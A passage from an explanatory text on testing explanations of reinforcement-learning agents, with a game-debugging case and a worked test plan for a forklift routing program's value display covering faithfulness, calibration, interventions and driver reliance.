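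Even at 0.46, more than half the predictions were wrong. The comparison also somewhat favours the proposed method, which checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark does. The researchers didn't give any other method the same number of extra runs of the agent. The tests differ between explanations and may be easier for one that makes a few simple claims, so the researchers recommend also using a fixed set of test states. A language model made all the predictions, so the results don't show whether people would understand the agents better.

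A display of values alone, such as "right 6.2, down 3.5", would give the evaluator almost nothing to test, because it does not imply how the agent will act after any particular change. Adding "because of the puddle" makes the explanation testable.

### Doing a job with the explanation

Some explanations are meant to help people do a task, and researchers can measure whether they help. Xiong and colleagues describe a case from a fighting game made by their company, NetEase. Its computer-controlled fighters attacked twice before using a special move, while expert players attack once. Shapley values for the second attack suggested that the fighter had not used the special move because it was unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug. After an attack, the game failed to register that the fighter was still on the ground. Once they fixed this, the fighters learned the expert combination.

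This is good evidence that the explanation was useful, because it led the engineers to a fault they could confirm independently. But one success doesn't show how often such explanations mislead them.

For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, how long the team takes and how often its members get in each other's way. They note that a team may do well without any explanation, and recommend that every study include a group that gets none. Their lists don't include how often people follow an agent's wrong advice, which the team's score may not reveal if the advice is usually right.

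### A test plan for one value display

Suppose a Q-learning program advises forklift drivers which of two aisles to take. Its screen divides the expected reward for each aisle by type:

| Aisle | Time | Collisions | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −2 | −3 | +10 | 5 |
| right | −4 | 0 | +10 | 6 |

The program recommends the right aisle, and the screen shows "fewer collisions" as the reason. Four tests would cover the main ways this display could mislead. The researchers should decide what counts as a failure before collecting data.

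**Does the value drive the advice?** The researchers take 1,000 recorded situations and swap the two totals inside the program just before it chooses. The recommendation should switch every time, and the display fails if it doesn't. As a control, they add 100 to both totals, which should not change the recommendation. Checking that the tallest bar matches the advice is not enough, because the rule-following robot would pass that test. The display would also fail if the bars came from a separate network trained to imitate the program, because swapping that network's outputs would not change the advice. The bars might still be useful as forecasts, but the screen should not present them as the reason for the advice.

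**Is the value calibrated?** The researchers compare predicted with obtained returns, as described earlier, and group the results by situation. They also need runs that take the aisle the program advised against. The two predicted totals differ by 1, so an error of 1 in that difference could cancel the program's preference. The display fails if the predicted difference is off by 1 or more on average in any common situation. Suppose that near the loading doors the program predicts 6 for the right aisle and 5 for the left, but simulated trips earn 2 and 5, so its advice there is wrong. Drivers should not rely on the bars after such a failure, though the failure does not make the bars unfaithful.

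**Do interventions support the stated reason?** If pallets in the left aisle account for the collision bar, removing them should raise that bar from −3 to 0. The left aisle's total would then be 8, and the program should recommend it. The pallets must stay out for the whole trip, because the bar covers collisions further along the aisle. Changing the labels on the pallets should have no effect. The display fails if the collision bar stays near −3 without the pallets, or if new labels change it as much as removing the pallets does. If the program passed the swap test, its values do determine its advice, so a failure here would be a fault in the reason given for those values.

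**Do drivers rely on the program less where it is wrong?** The researchers randomly assign drivers to see the advice with or without the bars. Everyone gets the same advice, including some of the wrong advice from near the loading doors. The errors should look ordinary and should not be so frequent that drivers learn to distrust everything. These are some possible results:

| Display | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions if 10% of the advice is wrong |
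|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| With bars, more selective | 90% | 40% | 87% |
| With bars, more compliant | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| With bars, more suspicious | 70% | 40% | 69% |

The display passes only if drivers become more selective about which advice they follow. It fails if they follow wrong advice at least as often as before, or if they follow all advice less often. Counting correct decisions instead would favour the compliant drivers. The researchers should also ask drivers how confident they are and whether they like the bars, to check whether those answers predict what they do.

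This last test needs many more people than most studies of explanations have had. If each driver makes one decision about wrong advice, a study needs about 97 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Several decisions per driver would reduce that number, but by less than it might seem, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.
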